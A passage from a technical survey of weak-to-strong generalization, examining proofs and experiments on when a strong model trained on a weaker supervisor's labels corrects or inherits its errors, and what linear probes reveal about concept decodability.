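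dσ²/n + Σ (p_k/p*) exp(−m(β*·β′)²/(36σ²))

where d is the number of inputs, σ² is the noise variance, p* is the target's prior probability, and the sum runs over the wrong concepts. In the example with σ² = 1, the second term is 0.17 for 100 examples and about 0.0001 for 500.

The supervisor's mistakes disappear because they do not match any of the strong model's K concepts. If β′ were one of those concepts, it would fit the examples better than β*, and refinement would lead the student to β′ instead. The theorem excludes this case by requiring β′ to be perpendicular to every concept except the target.

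In the pirate experiment, another model graded answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 1 to 10. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style after refinement. When an intermediate model was instead trained on the supervisor's labels and then used to train GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 3.8 and 8.4. Refinement also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics where naive fine-tuning failed, but gave GPT-4o-mini only limited gains.

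A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), finds that refinement can leave a permanent error too. In this broader model, the distortion in the supervisor's answers is unknown, and the student may keep giving some weight to the wrong concepts. An alternative procedure, which estimates the strong model's concepts and the supervisor's separately and then matches them, does converge to the target. It requires that the data determine each concept uniquely and that the supervisor's version of a concept stay closer to its own counterpart than to any other. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues tested the procedure on a toy persona task and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

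The first of these papers still assumes linearity, because its concepts are all linear functions of the input. The follow-up allows nonlinear concepts, so the approach doesn't depend on linear decodability. It requires the student to have the concept already, but not the supervisor's version of it. Prompting can show that a model can talk like a pirate and stay accurate. Showing that the model has no ready-made version of the supervisor's mistakes is much harder.

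### A mistake that defeats all three

Suppose the supervisors all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will label every paraphrase of the claim as true, so no correctly labelled neighbours can correct the mistake. Averaging over supervisors does not remove it either. A student that has read many people repeating the claim may also have already learned to answer as they would, and refinement could select that behaviour. None of the three guarantees then ensures a correction, even if the truth is linearly decodable. Each requires something that makes the concept easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's errors.

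## Can full fine-tuning learn a concept that frozen features do not expose?

Full fine-tuning changes the student's features, so the student can learn functions outside the span of its original features. Training then no longer projects the labels onto a fixed span, and the result can depend on the initial weights and when training stops. The existing proofs replace linear decodability with assumptions about the data or about what the student learned in pre-training.

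### Small weight changes

If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the student still behaves like a linear head, but on a larger set of features. Let F(x; W) be the student's output on input x with weights W, and suppose training changes the weights from W₀ to W₀ + Δ. To a first approximation,

F(x; W₀ + Δ) ≈ F(x; W₀) + Σ Δᵢ ∂F/∂Wᵢ

The derivative ∂F/∂Wᵢ is the rate at which the output on x changes as weight i changes. At W₀, it is a fixed number for each input, so each weight supplies one gradient feature, and the changes Δᵢ act as the weights of a linear head on these features. Wu and Sahai use this approximation to justify studying fine-tuning through linear models. For the weights of a linear output layer, the gradient features are the ordinary features, so the span of all the gradient features contains the span of the ordinary ones.

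The coin example shows what the extra features can add. Suppose a student has two hidden units, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), where ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is the sum of the two units minus 1. Because u is always +1 or −1, the units equal (1 + u)/2 and (1 − u)/2, so a linear head on them can express only linear combinations of u and a constant.

Now let fine-tuning add a small dependence on z, so that the units become ReLU(u + δz) and ReLU(−u − δz). When u = +1, the first unit gives 1 + δz and the second gives 0. When u = −1, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1 − δz. The student's output is therefore δuz, which equals uz when δ = 1 and which no linear head on u and z can express.

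Fine-tuning can also move the same two weights in the other direction, adding δz inside the ReLU of both units. The output then becomes δz, so the student can copy a supervisor's error in z, which the original units could not express. The gain identity still applies, with the span of the gradient features replacing the original span. For small weight changes, linear decodability is therefore still the relevant condition, but the concept has to be linear in the gradient features.

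Real fine-tuning also has far more gradient features than labels. Wu and Sahai put typical fine-tuning sets at fewer than 100,000 examples, while the models have billions of weights. The outcome then depends, as it does for a linear head with fewer labels than features, on how strongly the features express the truth and the supervisor's errors. Pre-training determines how strongly they express each.

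Moniri and Hassani cite evidence that fine-tuning large models often stays close to this linear regime, but note that it can also leave it. When it does, the gradient features change during training, so no fixed span describes what the student can learn.

### Hard evidence that appears next to easy evidence

*From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes gradient descent in such a case. Each input has three patches in random order, like pieces of a photograph. Two carry signals about the correct answer, and the third carries random noise. In photographs of dogs, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one, because the tail takes up only a small part of the image.

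In the model, the easy signal is one fixed vector for "yes" and another for "no". The hard signal for "yes" is a vector ν or its negative −ν, with equal probability, and the hard signal for "no" is a different vector with a random sign. An input can contain two easy signals, two hard ones, or one of each.

The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. Each input with two hard signals has an equally likely mirror image, in which both signals and the noise have the opposite sign. The correct answer is the same for both inputs, but the supervisor's output changes sign, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on these hard-only inputs is therefore 50%, however many true labels it trains on. On all other inputs it can use the easy signal, and the paper proves that it makes almost no mistakes there.

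The student has a hidden layer of ReLU units and starts from small random weights, without pre-training. One unit can respond to ν and another to −ν, and the two don't cancel because ReLU turns negative responses into 0.

The student learns the hard signal from the mixed inputs. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the easy signal, so the hard signal in the same input also gets the right label. Suppose 40% of inputs are easy-only, 30% are mixed and 30% are hard-only. In 100 inputs, hard signals appear 30 times in mixed inputs, always with the right label, and 60 times in hard-only inputs, with the right label about half the time. In total, they appear about 60 times with the right label and 30 with the wrong one. A student that follows the majority can then correct the supervisor on hard-only inputs.

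The paper proves that, with plentiful data, training can be stopped at a point where the student gives the true answer on every training input, including those the supervisor mislabeled. At that point, its error on new inputs is also close to zero. The proof requires mixed inputs to be much more common than hard-only ones, although the simulations use the equal shares above.

Training for longer can undo the correction. The logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the student's output multiplied by the ±1 label. Once the student predicts correctly with outputs of size 3, this factor is about 0.05 for an example with the right label and 0.95 for one with the wrong label. Each wrong label then counts about 20 times as much as each correct one, so the wrong labels can outweigh the correct ones despite being in the minority. The paper offers this as an explanation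 for its simulation results but does not prove it.

When data is scarce, the student instead memorises the noise in each training input and so fits every label, including the wrong ones. It is still almost perfect on new inputs if the number of labels is above a certain threshold. Below a similar threshold, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so the lower bound alone does not rule out a gain over the supervisor.

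In simulations with 2,000-dimensional patches, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate, close to the 85% expected if it guesses on 30% of inputs. A student trained on 75 labels did about as well as the supervisor. A student trained on 2,000 labels fitted all of them and ended up more accurate than the supervisor. A student trained on 20,000 labels was almost perfect early on, then got worse as it fitted the supervisor's mistakes. More labels can therefore produce a worse student if training continues to the end.

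The paper also tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, with the digits 4 to 9 dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard. The student gained about 2 percentage points over its supervisor with 1,000 or 1,500 labels and less than 1 point with 2,000 or 2,500. The standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was 1 to 4 points, so these results only weakly support the predicted rise and fall.

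### Skills the supervisor lacks

The student's knowledge of the hard part can also come from pre-training. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both reasoning and vocabulary. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, so a pre-trained student may already have it. The supervisor can teach the vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language.

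The target is the sum of an easy function and a hard function, each depending on its own direction in the input. Only the easy function has an overall linear trend along its direction. The inputs are normally distributed, and both models are networks with one hidden layer.

The supervisor starts with random weights. After one gradient step on true labels, its hidden weights are partly aligned with the easy direction but not with the hard one. The student's hidden weights start out partly aligned with the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step on the supervisor's labels, the student's weights align with both directions.

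The theorem describes only the hidden weights. It does not bound the student's error, and training an output layer on the same labels could eliminate the advantage. Suppose the target is u + z, the supervisor has learned only u, and the student has both features. A linear head fully trained on the supervisor's labels learns only u, because the labels contain no information about z, so the student does no better than the supervisor.

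If the student's output instead starts at z, thanks to pre-training, gradient descent gradually replaces z with u. Halfway through, the output is 0.5u + 0.5z and the squared error is 0.5, compared with the supervisor's 1. By the end of training, the error is back to 1. Training has to stop while the student still has the skill its supervisor lacks. Moniri and Hassani likewise warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

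### A known subspace

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the true reward is a sum of terms, one for each task, and each term is a nonlinear function of a single direction in a d-dimensional input. The paper assumes that pre-training has narrowed each direction down to an s-dimensional subspace without identifying the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network specialised in one task, and its units point almost exactly along that task's direction.

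Each training step works as follows:

1. The student generates an input, nearly always from the subspace for the supervisor's task.
2. The supervisor gives it a label y.
3. The algorithm limits the size of y and replaces it with y·eʸ.
4. Each hidden unit turns slightly towards the direction that increases the correlation between the student's output and the new label.

The third step makes the direction easier to find. The target has no linear or quadratic trend along its direction, so the original labels pull a unit only weakly toward it while the unit is still far from aligned. But y·eʸ is roughly y + y², and y² can have a quadratic trend even when y has none. For a fourth-degree target, this makes the pull proportional to the unit's alignment a instead of a³, where a is the cosine of the angle between the unit's direction and the target's. A random unit in a 128-dimensional subspace has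 an alignment of about 0.09, so the initial pull is stronger by a factor of order 100.

The paper proves that, up to logarithmic factors, about s^(3/2) steps, each using one label, are enough to align a fixed fraction of the task's units with the target direction. This number does not depend on the full dimension d, and for s = 128 it is about 1,450. Ordinary gradient descent without the subspace needs about d³ labels for a fourth-degree target, or about a billion when d = 1,024. Both figures leave out constants.

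A simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128 ran for 10,000 steps. Units that started with the right signs and enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the first task's direction. Units for a second task kept an alignment of about 1 with their own direction. When the same student was instead fine-tuned on true labels, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, the first task's units had not converged after 20 million steps, and the second task's units had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the first task's direction.

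The two methods differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, so this does not mean that weak labels are better than true ones. True labels used in the same way would have at least as strong a guarantee, because a perfect supervisor also satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

The result requires the target function to be even, meaning that it has the same value at x and −x. The guarantee also never brings the student's alignment error below the supervisor's own, so it does not show the student outperforming the supervisor on the supervisor's task. The student's advantage is that it keeps the directions for other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had.

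The paper does not analyse the output layer. It notes that training this layer on the supervisor's labels would push the weights on the other tasks' units to zero, as in the example with u and z. The theorem therefore shows that the student finds and keeps useful features, but not that its error is lower than the supervisor's.

### A start near the target

Yao and colleagues assume that pre-training gives the student an approximate direction. The target is f(θ·x), where θ is a unit vector and f is a nonlinear function with no linear or quadratic trend. The supervisor and student both already have the correct f. The supervisor computes f(θ′·x) for a somewhat wrong direction θ′, and the student computes f(w·x) and has to learn w.

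In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has an alignment of about 1/√d with the target, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that in the limit of large d, a student with a random start makes no progress if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, even when it trains on true labels. A random start can succeed with many more examples, on the order of d² for a cubic target.

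They model pre-training as a search for the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to θ, the student starts inside a cap, a region around θ of radius R, where the average gradient satisfies

∇L(w)·(w − θ) ≥ μ‖w − θ‖² − φ‖w − θ‖

Here L is the loss on the supervisor's labels, ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, μ measures the pull towards θ, and φ is an upper limit on the bias that the supervisor adds to the gradient. The theorem states that the student then stays in the cap with high probability, and that on average

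‖w − θ‖² ≤ rR² + (1 − r)(2φ²/μ² + κ)

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The factor r falls from 1 towards 0 as training continues, and κ is noise that depends on the step size.

Yao and colleagues calculate guaranteed cap radii of 0.6°, 2.7° and 6.1° for three choices of f. Only the function that gives 0.6° meets the theorem's condition on trends. The function that gives 2.7° has a quadratic trend, and the one that gives 6.1°, a smoothed ReLU, has a linear trend. The 0.6° example also assumes that the inputs vary only 5% more along the favoured direction than along any other. Under the theorem's condition, finding that direction accurately enough would then take more than six million unlabelled examples per input dimension.

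The guarantee is for the worst case, and Yao and colleagues report a much wider region in simulation. With strong enough signals, μ was still larger than φ at about 50° from the target, which suggests that the calculated radii are very cautious. However, the simulation does not test the hard case that the theorem addresses, because it used f(s) = 2tanh³(s), which always increases with s and so has a linear trend.

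The bound on the student's distance from the truth does not include the supervisor's distance, so the bound alone does not show whether the student beats its supervisor. We can compare the two distances using the gradient condition.

1. If w = θ′, the student reproduces the supervisor's labels exactly. The loss is zero there, and so is its gradient.
2. If θ′ lies in the cap, putting w = θ′ into the gradient condition gives 0 ≥ μ‖θ′ − θ‖² − φ‖θ′ − θ‖, so the supervisor's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ.
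3. The bound on the student's squared distance never falls below 2φ²/μ², because the theorem's assumptions make R² larger than the final level. It is therefore always at least twice the supervisor's squared distance.

The theorem therefore cannot prove a gain at any point in training for a supervisor inside the cap. A student that stays in the cap would be closer to the truth than a supervisor outside it, but the theorem also assumes that φ is at most μR/2, which can rule out supervisors that far away. For the cubic f(s) = s³ − 3s and inputs that vary equally in all directions, μ is 9 and φ must be at least about 18 times the supervisor's distance from the truth, so that distance can be at most about a quarter of the cap's radius. The theorem proves that a pre-trained student stays near the truth, but in this case it does not show whether the student ever beats its supervisor.

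In the simulations, the supervisor's alignment with the target was 0.5. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did better, but they were already closer to the truth than the supervisor before training. A student whose pre-training direction had an alignment of only 0.4 provides stronger evidence of gains, because with a well-chosen step size it finished closer to the truth than its supervisor. With long training, students drifted back towards the supervisor's error, as expected when the supervisor's direction fits the labels perfectly. The simulated cubic again had a linear trend, because the inputs varied more along the target direction than the formula s³ − 3s allows for.

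### What takes the place of linear decodability

A linear head on the inputs would learn nothing in the last two models, because their targets depend on a single direction but are uncorrelated with every linear function of the input. To see this, let s = θ·x and suppose the inputs are normally distributed. The average of f(s) times any weighted sum of the inputs is then a multiple of the average of f(s)·s, which is zero because f has no linear trend. For example, if f(s) = s³ − 3s and s has variance 1, the average of f(s)·s = s⁴ − 3s² is 3 − 3 = 0.

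The decoding error ε is therefore at its maximum. A head trained on the supervisor's labels would also output 0, because those labels have the same form.

Before training, the student's hidden units are not much help in predicting the target either. In the simulation with s = 128, the 64 units for the target task started in random directions. If the units had a fourth-degree response, a linear head on all 64 would typically explain less than 0.01% of the target's variance.

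Gradient features change this only if the student starts near the target. Suppose the student has one unit, with output c·f(w·x), where f is the cubic and the inputs vary equally in all directions. Let a be the unit's alignment with the target. As a fraction of the target's mean square, the decoding error is 1 − a⁶ for a linear head on the unit and (1 − a²)²(1 + 2a²) for a linear head on the gradient features for c and w.

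| Starting alignment a | Angle | ε, head on the unit | ε, head on gradient features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.06 | 0.001 |

At 8°, the concept is almost exactly linear in the gradient features, so a small change in the weights can learn it. At 90°, the gradient features contain nothing about it. At angles in between, the unit has to turn a long way, and the concept becomes easier to decode as it turns. For a single unit with the same fourth-degree response as the target, an alignment of 0.95, as in the 1,024-dimensional simulation, would reduce the decoding error from nearly 1 to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 0.34. Full fine-tuning can make a concept more linearly decodable during training, whereas a frozen student needs it to be decodable from the start.

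The student needs rough information in advance about where the concept is. In these models, that means a subspace containing the concept's direction, or a starting point close to that direction, along with hidden units that have a suitable nonlinear response. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* has no pre-trained direction and relies on the data instead, because hard signals often appear alongside easy ones that the supervisor can detect.

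This knowledge explains how the student can learn the concept, but it does not stop the student from learning the supervisor's version instead. In the model that Yao and colleagues study, the supervisor's labels use the same function as the true labels but along a slightly different direction, so a student that starts close to the true direction may be just as close to the supervisor's. A guaranteed gain still requires something that separates the true concept from the supervisor's version, such as a stopping time, a limited number of labels, or many examples that the supervisor labels correctly for an easier reason.

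## Do gains in language models track linear decodability?

The formula for a linear head's error, ε + ‖Pe‖², does not apply under full fine-tuning because the features change. The proofs therefore do not settle whether concepts that are easier to decode at the start produce larger gains, so researchers have measured decodability and gains in language models.

### Probes before and after training on weak labels

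Burns and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023, on a subset of their language tasks. All their probes used the model's final activations.

| Training | Labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original features | True | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning | True | 82% |
| Full fine-tuning, then a linear probe on the new features | Weak, then true | 78% |

If the concepts had been completely linear in the original features, the probe should have done about as well as full fine-tuning, but it fell 10 points short. The third result comes from the same kind of probe, also trained on true labels, so its extra 6 points must come from changes in the features. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct concepts more linear, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning.

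The probe in the last row was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of the student fine-tuned on weak labels. The coin example shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is uz, the labels are uz + 0.5u, and fine-tuning adds the product uz to a student that started with features u and z. The student's output will still contain the error 0.5u, but a probe trained on true labels can now decode uz exactly. Burns and colleagues point to a similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers, but a linear head could recover the right answers from their features.

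These averages do not show whether gains were larger on the tasks where the concept was more linear. They also do not show how much the weak labels contributed, because Burns and colleagues did not probe a model fine-tuned on the same text with uninformative labels. Exposure to the text alone might have made the concepts more linear.

Another of their experiments, on the chatbot-preference task, suggests that text alone can help. Before training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations, including both preferred and rejected answers, without labels showing which was which. The performance gap recovered had been about 0.1, and this step added roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. The total reached 0.3 to 0.4 when the researchers also used true labels to choose when to stop training.

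Burns and colleagues expected this step to make the task more "salient", or easier to pick up in training. They reported no probe accuracies for it, so greater linear decodability is only one possible explanation. Another is leakage. People or stronger models wrote some of the answers, and learning to predict good answers may itself teach a model something about quality.

### Hundreds of checkpoints

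Yao and colleagues followed the relationship through pre-training, using 154 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion weights each. They trained each checkpoint as a student on 4,000 labels from a supervisor with about a billion weights. In one task the student picked the more harmless of two responses, and in the other the more helpful.

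The earliest students, which for Pythia were roughly the first 15 checkpoints, did not beat their supervisors. Student accuracy then rose and eventually levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. Linear probe accuracy followed a similar curve.

Yao and colleagues compared two predictors of the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints: the accuracy of a probe on the final layer, and the evaluation loss, a general measure of how badly a model predicts text. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. The rank correlation uses only the order of the checkpoints, and it is negative for loss because lower loss is better.

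| Student and task | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probes predict the student's accuracy substantially better than loss does. The Pythia results support this, but the OLMo results are mixed, with loss having a slightly higher R² for helpfulness and a stronger rank correlation for harmlessness. R² may also exaggerate the probe's advantage on Pythia. Loss typically falls steeply and then flattens, so a straight line can fit it poorly even when it orders the checkpoints well. The probe's lead on Pythia is much smaller by rank correlation.

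A bigger problem is that pre-training improves almost everything at once. Suppose that 15 of the 50 checkpoints are poor and 35 are good, and that the good ones average 10 points higher on both probe accuracy and student accuracy. Suppose also that the two accuracies vary independently within each group, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. R² across all 50 checkpoints would still be 0.71, although within either group a checkpoint's probe accuracy would not help predict its student's accuracy. The very small p-values that Yao and colleagues report do not rule this out. Such p-values also normally assume independent observations, and successive checkpoints from one training run are not independent.

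A better test would use the later checkpoints, once the curves have levelled off, to see whether checkpoints with unusually good probes also make unusually good students. It would also help to compare students with the same ceiling, because a checkpoint with better features may learn more from any labels, weak or true.

The correlation could be partly built in, depending on how the students were trained, and the paper gives two descriptions of the training. The main text reports accuracy from a linear head "attached to the frozen backbone", which means that the features did not change. An appendix describes fine-tuning the models for one pass through the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a typical value for training a whole model. If the features were frozen, the student and the probe were the same kind of head on the same model, trained on different labels. The student's squared error would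 then include the decoding error ε that the probe estimates, so some correlation would be almost unavoidable. If the students were fully fine-tuned, the correlation is more informative.

The paper's theorem does not resolve this, because it covers only targets that a linear head on the inputs cannot learn.

### What the supervisor could not learn

Yao and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and varied the student, whereas Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used one student with many supervisors. In the second design, the decoding error ε stays constant and only the inherited error changes.

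Their measure follows from the geometry of linear heads. Suppose the supervisor is also a linear head on frozen features, trained on unlimited true labels. Let P_w be the projection onto the span of those features.

1. The supervisor's labels are g = P_w f, so its error is e = −(I − P_w)f, the part of the concept that its features cannot express, with a minus sign.
2. The student inherits Pe = −P(I − P_w)f.

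The inherited error is therefore the part of the concept that the student could have learned but the supervisor could not. The supervisor's labels omit this part, so the student learns to omit it too.

In an example adapted from the paper, u and t are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The target is u, which is also the student's only feature. The supervisor's only feature is √0.6 u + √0.4 t, a noisy version of the target. Trained on true labels, the supervisor outputs about 0.6u + 0.49t, with a squared error of 0.4. The student is trained on those outputs but cannot represent t, so it learns 0.6u. This removes the noise but keeps the supervisor's shortfall of 0.4u, leaving a squared error of 0.16.

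Xue and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for limited data and penalised weights. The projections become softer, so directions that are only weakly represented in the features count for less.

Calculating the inherited error requires the true concept f, so Xue and colleagues use the worst case instead, which is the greatest length that P(I − P_w)h can have for any function h of length one. This depends only on the two models' features, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. In the example, the squared worst case is 0.4, while the actual squared inherited error is 0.16. If the concept is known to be linearly decodable from the student, we need to consider only functions h in the student's span, and the limit falls to exactly 0.16. If the concept is not linearly decodable, they prove a bound with an extra term for the error of a student trained on true labels.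 Linear decodability therefore tightens the limit in this example, but the measure does not require it.

One test of the measure used 52 language models, two as students and 50 as supervisors. One student, NV-Embed-v2, turns text into lists of numbers. It had 22 supervisors and learned only a linear head, on two datasets of moral judgments. The other, Qwen-7B, had 28 smaller supervisors and was fully fine-tuned on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. The more the student could learn that the supervisor could not, the higher the student's error tended to be.

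The measure has four adjustable settings, and choosing them well requires some true labels. For NV-Embed-v2, Xue and colleagues chose the settings using half the supervisors and tested them on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the average rank correlation with the student's error was 0.885 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. For Qwen-7B, they reported the best of 98 combinations of settings for each dataset, which makes the measure look better than it is. Even the worst combination, however, gave a correlation of around 0.6.

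For the fully fine-tuned student, activations from throughout the model worked better than those from the last layer alone. Last-layer probes, like those in the studies by Burns and Yao, may therefore miss some of what full fine-tuning can use.

These correlations are with the student's error, not its gain. If all the supervisors' features lie in the student's span, for example, the student never gains anything, but its error still rises and falls with theirs. A measure could therefore track the student's error perfectly without predicting its gain. Xue and colleagues showed that their measure predicts error better than model size does among the smaller supervisors, but the supervisor's own accuracy would be a harder benchmark to beat. Their results support the theory's account of inherited error, even under full fine-tuning, but they do not test the role of linear decodability because the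 student's original features never varied within an experiment.

### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared supervisors and students by their answers instead of their features. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of yes/no questions would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

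Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights and students of 7 to 9 billion. The more similar a student was to its supervisor before training, the less it improved, with a correlation of −0.85. This broadly fits the theory, since a student is more likely to copy mistakes that its own features already predispose it to make.

However, they measured improvement from a different starting point. They compared the fine-tuned student with a version of the same model in which they had trained only a classifier head. The average accuracies were:

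| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student with only a head trained | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student fine-tuned on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student fine-tuned on true labels | 86.3% |

The student improved by 7.4 points. The first 4.1 points brought it level with its supervisor, and the remaining 3.3 put it ahead, a gain that corresponds to a performance gap recovered of about 0.46.

This starting point alone could produce much of the correlation. When a concept is hard to decode linearly, a linear head does little better than guessing. Its answers agree with the supervisor's only about as often as expected by chance, so κ is close to zero, and fine-tuning has plenty of room to improve on the head. Poor linear decodability would therefore appear alongside low similarity and a *large* improvement. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor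 and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It remained statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the variation left after accounting for that difference.

Similarity also varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 training runs are closer to 15 independent observations than to 180. Goel and colleagues also tried three other supervisors but dropped them because training on their labels made the student worse on some tasks. Dropping them removed some of the cases that a theory of when gains occur most needs to explain.

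Their most useful result here comes from sorting the test questions by which models got them right. When the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. When the supervisor was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. When both were wrong, it was right only about 12% of the time, which is close to the share of answers (around 10%) that change anyway after retraining on a different half of the data. The weak labels evidently led the student to some correct answers that training on true labels did not. A probe of the student's features cannot predict this part of the gain, because it depends on which questions the supervisor gets right.

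### Holding capability fixed

A decisive experiment would compare students that are equally capable overall but differ in how well a linear probe can decode the concept. Ordinary pre-training rarely separates capability from decodability, but in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a possible source of such students in checkpoints of OLMo3, a newer open model family. Across these checkpoints, loss and standard benchmark scores were stable while other behaviour changed abruptly.

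In one test, the prompt contained worked sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by an unsolved sum whose answer was 8. A model that continued the pattern would answer 4. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. One further training step barely changed the model's answer probabilities, so these swings do not seem to come from the last few training examples.

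Another test is closer to weak supervision. The model received correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then had to classify surprising truths and common misconceptions. The examples fit both "is true" and "sounds true", and checkpoints differed in which one they followed. A weak supervisor's labels can leave the same ambiguity.

Wen and colleagues did not train students on weak labels or compare linear probes, but their checkpoints could be used for an experiment that does:

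1. Choose checkpoints with similar loss that also reach the same accuracy after full fine-tuning on true labels. This holds the ceiling fixed.
2. Train one linear probe to predict the concept and another to predict the supervisor's mistakes. The second is necessary because features that make the concept easier to decode may also make the mistakes easier to copy.
3. Train every checkpoint on the same weak labels, once with frozen features and once with full fine-tuning. The algebra already links probe accuracy to the frozen student's error, so the fully fine-tuned students provide the real test.
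4. Repeat this with several concepts and separate pre-training runs, because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training.

If the checkpoints with better concept probes gained more under full fine-tuning, with the same ceiling and equally decodable mistakes, this would be much stronger evidence that gains depend on linear decodability than the existing correlations are. If they did not, Yao and colleagues' correlation would more likely reflect general progress in pre-training.

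Even then, whatever made the concept more linear in one checkpoint might have changed something else that affects the gains. A stricter test would train two copies of a single checkpoint, one to encode the concept linearly and the other to encode it only as a product of features, such as uz for a student with features u and z. If both copies reached the same accuracy when fine-tuned on true labels, a difference in their gains from weak labels would be hard to attribute to overall capability.

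## What does the success or failure of a linear probe show?

The assumption that a student can linearly decode the target concept is one case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues follow Lewis Smith (2024) in distinguishing a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a network uses, from a weak form, which covers some of them. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the nonlinear concept.

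Neither form shows whether a particular student can decode a particular concept, so someone has to train a probe to find out. Lee and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and check whether the output changes as expected. A new linear head needs only a decodable concept, because it can decode the concept from the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

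### Probing for the wrong concept

Othello players take turns placing discs, and each move flips some of the opponent's. In the earlier example, linear probes distinguished "mine" from "yours" far better than black from white. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that nonlinear probes recovered the board accurately but linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

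In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed the same model using the labels "mine" and "yours". The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained copy of the model | 37% |
| No model: the most common state of each square at that move | 62% |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75% |
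| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Over a full game, about 46% of the squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. The linear probe scored 75%, so it had probably learned very little about colour.

The model has little need to encode colour directly, because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses its encoding of "mine" and "yours". When they pushed the activations along one of these directions for a single square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10.

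Redefining the concept from colour to ownership reconciles the probe results with the linear representation hypothesis, but it does not help a student whose supervisor labels discs as black or white. The head still has to learn colour, which depends on both ownership and whose turn it is. Anyone who knows this can train one head on black's turns and another on white's, because "black" always means "mine" in the first set of positions and "yours" in the second. For most concepts, though, nobody knows which hidden fact to split the data on.

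### Circles

Some concepts stay nonlinear no matter how carefully we choose the question. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. They describe this encoding as linear in that the circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in that no single direction captures it.

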